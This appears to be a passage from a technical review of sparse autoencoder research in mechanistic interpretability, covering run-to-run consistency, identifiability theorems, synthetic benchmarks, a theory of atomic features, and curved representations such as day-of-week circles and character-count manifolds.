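Other researchers treat disagreement between runs as a problem to solve. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure. After tuning for consistency, its Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired decoder directions. This doesn't contradict the 42 percent, which is the share of latents that match. Frequent latents were the most consistent,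 with an average of 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for the rarest.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on part of a dataset with one trained on all 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in the full-data SAE rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already about as good as with the full data, so two SAEs can reconstruct about equally well and still differ in most of their latents.

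Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions, and no two different sums of this kind produce the same vector. Given suitable examples, any two dictionaries that meet this condition and reconstruct everything perfectly with $k$ latents must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. For $d$ latents, the theorem guarantees a suitable set of

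$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 latents and 3 active at a time, that is 940,800. In their experiment on artificial data of that size, Top-K SAEs came close to the true directions with only 50,000. The requirement of perfect reconstruction is a bigger obstacle, because no SAE on a real language model meets it.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) relax that requirement in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give both nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations on each input. They prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because with some dictionaries two encoders can represent the same inputs equally well using different latents.

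Ordinary Top-K SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between paired directions. But when two of these SAEs processed the same token, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in each corresponded. Someone explaining the model's behaviour on that token would get a substantially different list of causes from each SAE.

Nelson and colleagues tried three changes: letting latents take negative values, penalising overlap between directions likely to be active together, and using an encoder that refines its estimate over several steps. On artificial data with 4,096 known features, the three changes together gave almost perfect agreement. This test somewhat overstates the improvement over ordinary Top-K SAEs, because the artificial features were negative half the time and an ordinary latent can't be negative. On Pythia, allowing negative values alone raised the overlap from about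 23 to 31 of 40 latents. Adding the other two changes brought it back down to about 22, although that version had the lowest reconstruction error. They suspect that the remaining obstacle is the training process.

The theorem also requires that, for any two features, the data include pairs of inputs that have one of them in common and nothing else. A parent feature and its child, such as punctuation and comma, can't meet this condition. A comma is always punctuation, so any two inputs that share the comma feature also share the punctuation feature. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the hierarchies that cause splitting and absorption.

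Agreement between training runs also doesn't show that a dictionary is right. With an L1 penalty and enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest loss in the toy example has one merged latent for each mark. If every run found that dictionary, they would all agree perfectly, but none would have a punctuation latent.

### When the true features are known

Dictionaries can disagree even if a true set of features exists. Training may fail to find those features, or the activation vectors may not contain enough information to identify them. Experiments with artificial data can distinguish these possibilities from the absence of a true set, because the researchers choose the features themselves.

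*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment on synthetic data with 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The researchers built each data point from about 20 features and trained four types of SAE with the correct width and L0. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

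The fourth type, an ordinary Top-K SAE, recovered 99.9 percent. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, but the other three types did not use it. The researchers suggest that Top-K's strict limit on the number of active features for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but the Top-K SAE recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. The features they found were almost all among the most common. An SAE can therefore score fairly well on reconstruction and still miss most of the features known to exist.

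These numbers may not carry over to language models. Top-K and BatchTopK differed greatly in stability on the artificial data with equally common features, but Gerasimov and colleagues found them almost equally stable on GPT-2. The artificial features also had no hierarchy or correlations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It includes correlations between features and arranges 10,880 of the features in parent-child trees. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they assumed that dictionaries for real models also have too few latents to represent every feature.

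Each latent received a score for how well its firing predicted the presence of the true feature most similar to it. The best type of SAE, the Matryoshka SAE, averaged an F1 score of about 0.88, while probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. This gap is much smaller than the one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly because the score covers only features that some latent resembles. With 4,096 latents, at least three quarters of the true features have no latent of their own.

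Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but did poorly at matching the true features. These SAEs choose their active latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlapped more. The SAEs used these accidental overlaps, so their reconstructions improved while their latents matched the true features less well.

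Dictionaries can disagree even when a true set of features exists. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. The first figure counts only the 80 best-matched latents, while the second counts all 160, including the spare ones that differ from run to run. Two wide dictionaries can therefore share a correct set of features despite low overall agreement.

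Gerasimov and colleagues tested SAEs on 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. In the plane, they found the right region but divided it differently in each run, and a given latent had only about a 25 percent chance of recurring. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also fall in regions that recur across seeds, even though the individual latents don't. The researchers caution that this may not explain all of the instability, but it shows how activations could determine the space the features span without determining the individual features.

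Disagreement between dictionaries therefore doesn't show that no true set of features exists. Each of these experiments had a true set, and SAEs still missed or disagreed about part of it. But the experiments can't show that language models have a true set, because the researchers put the features in themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say SAEs are limited by their design and training, not by the hypothesis that features are directions. Their experiment shows that SAEs would have trouble recovering features even if the hypothesis were true, but not that it is true of language models. Showing that requires separate evidence, such as tests of Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features.

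### Choosing the level of detail

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try SAEs of several widths and use whichever suits the task. Researchers can follow this advice without deciding whether a single true set of features exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, similarly recommends treating an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, since others may reconstruct them equally well.

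For some tasks, this is clearly reasonable. Someone sorting a large collection of documents by topic can choose broad or narrow latents, depending on how much detail they need. The labels have to be accurate but needn't match the model's own categories. Song and colleagues reply that even a practical decomposition is more useful if it is stable, because otherwise researchers have to reinterpret the latents after every training run.

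The advice works less well when the task is to explain what the model does. Researchers can choose which question to ask, such as why the model starts new clauses, but whether the relevant category is punctuation or commas depends on the model's computation.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that one can judge whether latents and concepts correspond one to one only after stating how fine-grained the concepts should be. A dictionary with too few latents leaves concepts out or mixes them together, while one with too many has unused or redundant latents. The paper adds that even a perfect correspondence doesn't show that the latents explain the model's behaviour, which also depends on what later layers use in a particular context.

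Nelson and colleagues make a stronger claim: if mechanistic interpretability aims to find a model's true mechanism, two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms "surely cannot both be correct". That is true when the accounts conflict, but not when one is simply more detailed. Two accounts conflict if, for example, one implies that the model will treat a semicolon like a comma and the other implies that it won't. But "the model responded to a comma" and "the model responded to a punctuation mark" can both be true, and the remaining question is which better predicts how the model responds to other punctuation marks.

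However, the objection doesn't show that a single list of features is right for all purposes. If a model uses the category of punctuation to detect the end of a clause but the narrower category of commas to predict a lowercase letter, the model determines the right level of detail for each behaviour, and the two levels differ.

Choosing an SAE's width is also a crude way to choose a level of detail, because the same SAE describes different subjects at different levels. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, when the SAE was too narrow for all the features, the number of latents for a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.6 times as many latents. The same SAE can therefore have too many latents for a common subject and too few for a rare one. A width that captures legal Latin at the right level of detail,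 for example, may split punctuation too finely.

When explaining a model's behaviour, it makes more sense to choose a latent for each explanation than to choose one dictionary width for all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests three checks that could guide the choice. A latent is necessary if switching it off removes the behaviour, sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour, and specific if its effects match its concept and nothing else. For new clauses, a comma latent might be sufficient but not necessary, because the model would still start new clauses after periods. A punctuation latent could pass all three checks, and it might come from a different dictionary than the latent that best explains the lowercase letter.

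## Evidence that a single set of features exists

If a single large dictionary contained both a punctuation latent and a comma latent, researchers would not need a separate dictionary for each. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues made the strongest case so far that this is possible. They argue that a model has one list of basic features, that small dictionaries contain only the most common of them, and that larger dictionaries add rarer ones while keeping the common ones.

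### One list of atoms

Their theory starts from a single postulate about the vector $f(x)$ that a model produces for an input $x$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i = A\,z(x)$$

The $M$ directions $a_i$ are fixed and have length 1. For any input, at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are positive, and the rest are zero. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms. The weighted sum of atoms equals the vector exactly, with no remainder.

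The postulate also requires that the vector determines the strengths. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries must satisfy

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert.$$

If two inputs have different lists of strengths, the lists differ in at most $2K$ entries, so the inputs' vectors must differ too. This can hold with fewer dimensions than atoms. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that the number of features a layer can store in a linearly readable form can grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

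Now suppose a rival dictionary with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active latents also reproduces every vector exactly and satisfies the same kind of inequality. If the inputs are varied enough, Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem has three consequences:

- $k$ cannot be smaller than $K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the same dictionary, possibly in a different order.
- If $m < M$, then $k \ge 2K$.

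For example, if a model had a million atoms with at most 100 active at once, an exact dictionary with 999,999 latents would need at least 200 of them on some input. The proof links each atom to the latents needed to rebuild it. If an exact dictionary always needed fewer than $2K$ latents, these links would let each atom be matched with its own latent, so the dictionary would have at least as many latents as there are atoms. A second result, which holds for almost any choice of atom directions, gives a much higher bound for considerably smaller dictionaries. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, an exact dictionary a tenth smaller than the true one would need more than 300 latents on some input. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified the results in the proof checker Lean.

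However, punctuation inputs are not "varied enough" for the theorem to apply. The theorem requires inputs with every combination of $K$ atoms, in many different proportions, but no input contains the comma feature without the punctuation feature. In the toy example, the true dictionary has four atoms, $p$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, with two active on each mark, but three merged latents reproduce every mark exactly with only one active. If the inputs were varied enough, the theorem would rule out this smaller and sparser dictionary.

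### The most common atoms first

Real SAEs are not exact, and they may have far fewer latents than the model has atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, the recovery principle, about undersized dictionaries. It covers any dictionary of $m$ latents with at most $K$ active whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. If atom $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs, the dictionary recovers it whenever

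$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $T(m)$ is the total frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof is easiest to follow when each text has two active atoms. Suppose some texts combine "tennis" with "injury" in varying strengths, and others combine "tennis" with "final". To rebuild all the tennis-injury texts accurately, a dictionary needs two latents that span the same plane as those two atoms. It needs another such pair for the tennis-final texts. The two planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the pairs must share a latent that points that way.

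The guarantee is numerically weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of the width. Increasing the width 256-fold, from 512 to 131,072 latents, would then raise the guaranteed number 16-fold. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and think the bound can be improved.

The recovery principle also assumes that each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom, which again excludes parents and children. A third theorem covers families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It shows that a large enough dictionary has separate latents that fire with the parent and with each child.

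This result differs from the toy example, in which merged latents were always at least as good, because the theorem assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. A merged latent can only add the two directions in a fixed ratio. If both strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a latent halfway between the two directions loses an eighth of the squared length on average. In the toy example, both strengths were always 1, so the merged latent lost nothing. Whether a real dictionary keeps the parent therefore depends partly on how much these strengths vary in the underlying model.

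### Testing three predictions

The theorems imply that latents in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data should share latents, and that large dictionaries should contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained Top-K SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on the embeddings of about 90 million texts. The smallest SAEs kept 32 latents active per text, and the largest kept 128.

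To test whether directions persist across SAE widths, they matched each SAE's decoder directions one to one with those of every larger SAE. A direction counted as persistent if its match in every larger SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never be that similar.

| Width | Active latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Recur at the same width with another seed, Gemini |
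|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70 percent of the directions at width 4,096 appear in all five larger dictionaries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that widening a dictionary splits all its broad latents into narrower ones. Peng and colleagues compared when latents fire instead of their directions, and found that 60 percent persisted for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron.

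The share of directions that persist is lower at width 32,768, even though a direction there has to recur in only two larger dictionaries. But nearly half of the directions at that width also fail to recur in a dictionary of the same width trained with a different seed, so much of the loss may come from variation between training runs rather than from splitting. The number of persistent Gemini directions still rises across the three widths, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881. In the wider dictionaries, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

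These results are compatible with stitching experiments on GPT-2, in which many latents in a larger dictionary had no close counterpart in a smaller one. If larger dictionaries add atoms, they should contain such latents. Peng and colleagues instead looked for counterparts of small-dictionary latents in larger dictionaries.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of data, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, whereas at most 15 percent of principal components matched, with a median of 1 percent. This shows that the agreement doesn't come merely from similar overall variation in the datasets. But principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they aren't sparse and depend heavily on the data.

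To test the third prediction, they used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. For each label, they picked the latent and firing threshold that best fitted half of the data, then scored them on the other half. Average scores at every level, from kingdoms down to genera, were highest with a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072. The widest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 parent-child pairs, such as food and potatoes, or jazz and John Coltrane.

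In the hierarchy results, a larger dictionary offers more candidates for each label, so its best match should improve somewhat even if atoms don't exist. The partly random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored 0.69 on a similar probing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Peng and colleagues did not report such a baseline for their hierarchies.

The places are also a weaker test than they seem, because the continent and country latents didn't have to fire on the same text. No latent at any width could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers used questions such as "what continent is Paris in", and different questions for countries. A punctuation latent, by contrast, has to fire on the same token as a comma latent. Prefixes and species test more directly whether the general and specific latents fire on the same text.

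### How the "a" latent disappears and returns

In the Gemini dictionaries, the score of the latent for words starting with "a" falls and then recovers as width increases. To see what happens in between, Peng and colleagues wrote each smaller dictionary's direction for this latent as a mixture of latents from the largest dictionary, which they treated as stand-ins for atoms. The table shows the main parts of each direction and the share of words on which the latent fires.

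| Width | Latent | Main parts of its direction | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | General "a" | 0.91 a, 0.11 as, 0.08 ab | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | General "a" | 0.92 a, 0.10 ah | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.85 ab, 0.36 a | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | General "a" | a | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | ab | 75% | 0% | 0% |

At width 2,048, the general latent still points in almost the same direction as before, but it no longer fires on most words with these prefixes. The "ab" latent adds some of the "a" direction in its place. This effect, called absorption, is gone at the largest width. The directions in the last two rows are simple by construction because those latents are the stand-ins, but their firing rates are measured.

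Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule. In their account, a small dictionary has one molecule for a whole family, made up mostly of the parent with a little of each child. A medium-sized dictionary has a molecule for each parent-child pair, so no latent fires on the whole family. A large one has room for a separate latent for the parent and for each child. As the dictionary grows, punctuation would first get one blurred latent, then latents that each merge punctuation with commas, periods or question marks, and finally a clean latent for punctuation and for each of the three marks.

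Molecules could also explain latents that respond to loosely related things. One latent in the 4,096-wide Gemini dictionary fires on the word "transform" and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. Its direction has a cosine of 0.975 with a mixture of 17 latents from the largest dictionary, including ones for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. The mixture captures about 95% of the direction's squared length, while 17 directions picked in the same way from a random dictionary would capture about 10%.

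This reverses the result from meta-SAEs, which broke the latents of a wide dictionary into units resembling those of a narrow one. Both results could be right, because on the molecular account even a wide dictionary consists of molecules if it allows too few latents to be active at once. Peng and colleagues suspect this is true of the SAEs Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for different places in San Francisco have similar directions.

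The limit on active latents also explains the U shape. Merging "a" and "ab" in a small dictionary frees one of its 32 active latents for something else. This is why the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed 128 active latents at every width.

But the main series raised the width and the number of active latents together, and it included no dictionary with 131,072 latents and only 32 active. So the experiment doesn't show that extra width alone brings a parent back. Measurements on an inner layer of Gemma 2 2B suggest it wouldn't, because in a dictionary of 65,000 latents, absorption was common when 40 could be active and rare when 160 could. The return of the "a" latent is therefore better evidence for allowing more active latents than for making dictionaries wider.

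The same increase in active latents, from 32 to 128, also lowered the share of persistent directions at width 4,096, from 73 to 59 percent for Gemini and from 69 to 64 percent for Nemotron. The theorem assumes the same value of $K$ at every width. In these experiments, the number of active latents that kept the parent did not give the most stable directions.

### When a feature fires, but not where it points

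Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't give every feature a unique direction. Suppose that atom 1 is a parent and atom 2 its child, so that $z_1$ is above zero whenever $z_2$ is. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side adds and subtracts $\lambda z_2 a_1$, so both sides give the same vector. The parent on the right has strength $z_1 + \lambda z_2$, which is above zero on exactly the same inputs as $z_1$, and the child's strength is unchanged. Both sides therefore use the same number of latents, which fire on the same inputs, but the child's direction is different.

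For a comma with both strengths equal to 1, $\lambda = 0$ gives $p + c_1$. With $\lambda = 1$, the punctuation latent fires at 2 and the comma latent's direction is $c_1 - p$, which gives the same sum. Each dictionary has one latent that fires on all punctuation and one that fires only on commas, and we can't tell from the reconstruction which dictionary is the true one.

Negative values of $\lambda$ give the family of absorbing dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues studied. At $\lambda = -1$, the parent's strength on the comma is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the parent no longer fires. Peng and colleagues rule these dictionaries out by assuming that the child is sometimes much stronger than its parent. The parent's strength in an absorbing dictionary would then have to be negative on some inputs, which isn't allowed. But if a model's punctuation feature is always at least as strong as its comma feature,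 a dictionary with full absorption can still be exact. Nobody appears to have measured whether it is.

So the theory supports only a limited version of a "true basis". It determines when each feature is active, the parent's direction, and the plane containing both parent and child, but not the child's direction within that plane. In a deeper hierarchy, such as the species labels, a genus direction could shift by any mixture of the family, order, class, phylum and kingdom directions above it.

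The choice of comma latent hardly matters for sorting texts or finding examples of a concept, because those tasks depend on when a latent fires. It matters a great deal for interventions, because adding $c_1$ to an activation vector makes it more comma-like and leaves its punctuation component alone, whereas adding $c_1 - p$ also reduces that component. Two researchers who start from equally valid comma latents could therefore get different results. An experiment on later layers could help to choose between the latents by testing whether a unit that responds to the amount of punctuation follows $z_1$ or $z_1 + \lambda z_2$ on a comma.

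The freedom in $\lambda$ also affects comparisons between dictionaries. The cosine between $c_1$ and $c_1 - \lambda p$ falls below 0.7 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.02, so two dictionaries could agree perfectly on when the comma latent fires and still fail to match on direction.

In practice, the largest Gemini dictionary seems to have ended up near $\lambda = 0$. If the children are perpendicular to the parent and to one another, two siblings have a cosine of $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$. The median cosine among latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes was 0.14 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072, which correspond to $|\lambda|$ of about 0.4 and 0.09. The near-zero value is encouraging for anyone who wants clean directions, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and the wider dictionary also had twice as many active latents.

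### From embeddings to language models

Peng and colleagues derive their predictions from the postulate, so confirming the predictions doesn't prove the postulate. Text might contain common patterns that any sparse method would find repeatedly, whether or not the activations are exact sums of atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues saw a loss of stable latents on a GPT-2 with random weights, which counts against this explanation, though a similar control on the embedding models would be more relevant.

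Simulations show roughly how well the predictions should hold if the postulate is true. With artificial atoms and the correct number of active latents, 92 to 99 percent of latents persisted, judged by when they fired and under a stricter matching threshold. The figures for real embeddings, 60 and 66 percent, are much lower. Peng and colleagues could attribute the gap to molecules, an unsuitable number of active latents or imperfect training, but it might also mean that part of the embedding isn't a sparse sum of atoms. These explanations are hard to separate because, under the molecular account, any latent that disappears can be counted as a molecule. The account does predict that molecules disappear in sufficiently large dictionaries, but nobody can say how large without knowing $M$.

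The exact sum is also a strong assumption. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions whether networks represent everything as directions just because they represent many variables that way. A model could have a stable core of directions that produces most of the persistence Peng and colleagues found, and still represent other things differently.

Theories of SAE training disagree about how much trained dictionaries can reveal about atoms. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed SAEs mathematically and concluded that standard ones generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Nelson and colleagues add that researchers don't yet understand whether SAEs learn dictionaries that make the sparse code unique, and that the usual encoder is probably too simple to compute the best code. The recovery principle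 avoids both problems by assuming a well-behaved dictionary with a nearly optimal error. If real SAEs don't meet these assumptions, they could miss atoms that exist, and their stable latents might not be atoms.

Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* doesn't assume that atoms exist. In its theory, an L1 penalty keeps splitting the latents of very wide dictionaries until they describe individual data points. This doesn't directly contradict the theory of Peng and colleagues, which limits the number of active latents instead of their total strength. Their recovery principle also covers only dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has atoms, so it doesn't show that splitting stops in wider ones.

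The choice of models also limits what the results show about language models. An embedding is the model's final output. In a model that generates text, later layers process each token's activation vector further, and the question is whether those layers use a broad category. Peng and colleagues compare latents with labels and with other latents, but they don't change a latent to see how the model's behavior changes. A dictionary could pass all three tests with a latent that matches punctuation perfectly but has no effect on later layers.

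*Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* explains why this gap matters. It places features on a spectrum, from those that memorise particular inputs, through those that sort inputs into cases, to the primitives a network computes with. In its example, a network given blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes could treat them as four separate cases or compute with colour and shape. The uniqueness theorem selects the most economical description of the vectors, which doesn't have to be the one the network computes with.

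Agreement between models would at least suggest that the features are not peculiar to one network. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier abstract, lists such agreement as a further prediction. In the October paper, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents for Gemini were closely correlated in activity with a latent for Nemotron. That is far too many to be a coincidence, but only 8 percent of the dictionary. The paper's examples of shared latents, some less closely correlated, include ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code.

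Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next place to test the theory. Their paper is two months old and seems to have no published replies yet. Existing work on inner layers covers parts of the question. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) develops a separate theory of atoms, including conditions for a unique sparse code, and tests it on Gemma 2 models. Neurons and ordinary SAE features generally don't meet its criteria for atoms.

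Gerasimov and colleagues found more direct support for a common core of latents. They pooled the latents of several SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Dictionaries built from the latents that recurred least often did much worse. But all the pooled SAEs had the same width, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same latents appear in larger dictionaries.

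Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, on inner layers of Gemma 2 2B and two other models. More data made the latents more reproducible but didn't reliably reduce absorption. They also proved that if the best dictionary is unique, SAEs trained on less data converge to the same latents as SAEs trained on more. Peng and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect a unique best dictionary, but for a parent feature and its child, it guarantees only which inputs the latents fire on.

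## Categories that are not single directions

Peng and colleagues' theory and the design of an SAE both assume that each feature is one fixed direction, which is present to some degree or absent at each token. This seems reasonable for punctuation but fits less well for the day of the week or the length of a line, whose values have an order and distances between them. Language models represent some of these properties as circles or curves. An SAE covers a curve with many narrow latents, which looks like feature splitting even though the SAE hasn't missed a broad direction.

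### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for properties that need at least two dimensions. Their definition excludes properties that divide into independent parts, as location might divide into latitude and longitude, and properties that divide into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. Punctuation marks would be excluded for the second reason, since no token is both a comma and a period.

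"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and two others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century.

Mistral 7B also represents the days of the week in a circle, and appears to use it to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday. It answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a question about the other day. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without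 being able to do this task.

If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday might also have a meaning, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues saw some signs of this, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found strong evidence against it, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

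When Gupta and colleagues steered at a steady rate around the circle of days of the week at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has something more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. In that case, an SAE with one latent per day describes the states well, and the circle adds only which days are neighbours. They note that days are already discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous properties.

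### Counting characters

The length of a line of text is closer to continuous. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance.

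A curve uses fewer than the 150 dimensions needed to give each count its own perpendicular direction, but it still separates counts that would be too hard to tell apart along a single direction.

Ten of the ten million latents in the researchers' dictionary covered this curve, with two or three active at a time. For example, one fired at character counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another at 45 to 65. Changing the count within the six-dimensional space changed where the model broke lines, which shows that the model uses the curve.

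A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model represents a property as a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say the latents impose a "complexity tax" by breaking the model into many small pieces. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that open models have similar latents for position, and that automatically generated labels often missed these latents' role in counting.

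### Eight latents around a clock

A small example shows why an SAE covers a curve this way. Suppose a model represents the hour of the day as a point on a circle,

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; e_1 + \sin\theta\; e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and each hour adds 15 degrees to $\theta$. Tokens unrelated to time are at the centre.

Now give an SAE eight latents whose decoder directions point at midnight, 3 a.m., 6 a.m. and so on around the circle. If two may fire at once, they can rebuild any hour exactly:

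- At 3 a.m., only the 3 a.m. latent fires, with strength 1.
- At 4 a.m., it fires at 0.71 and the 6 a.m. latent at 0.37.
- At 4:30, both fire at 0.54.
- At 6 a.m., only the 6 a.m. latent fires.

Each latent is active for six hours, during which its activation rises and then falls. A real encoder can only approximate these activations, but adding more latents still lowers the loss, as the table shows. The error is the share of the vector's squared length that the SAE does not reconstruct.

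| Latents around the circle | Average error with one active latent | Average L1 penalty with two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |

The eight decoder directions here add up to zero, and there was no parent direction for "hour of the day" that the SAE could have lost. A researcher who found latents for "around 3 a.m." and "around 6 a.m." but none for "hour of the day" might wrongly think that the SAE had lost a parent feature.

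No single latent could fire on every hour and stay off on all other tokens. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a latent with a simple threshold can separate a category from everything else only if the convex hulls of the two don't overlap. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains a set of points. The hours lie on a circle, so their hull is the whole disc, including the centre, where the unrelated tokens are.

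The latents are also awkward to steer with. Adding the 3 a.m. direction at full strength to the vector for noon gives a vector that points at 7:30 a.m. and is about a quarter shorter than it should be. To turn noon into 3 a.m., a researcher has to know about the circle and rotate the vector around it.

### Curves in a real SAE

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured how SAEs represent curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three possibilities. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents fires together on the whole curve, and their directions span the space containing it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap. In *dilution*, many redundant latents overlap on every stretch. With artificial data, capture appeared only with an intermediate number of active latents.

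They trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and used a growing number of those latents to rebuild the activations for properties such as colour, temperature and age. Averaged over the properties and SAE types, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies. They conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

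When a category is split across several latents, each latent doesn't always cover one continuous range. In most SAEs, some latents for calendar years fired on every year with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher looking for a simple chain of neighbouring latents would miss this pattern.

### Categories as regions

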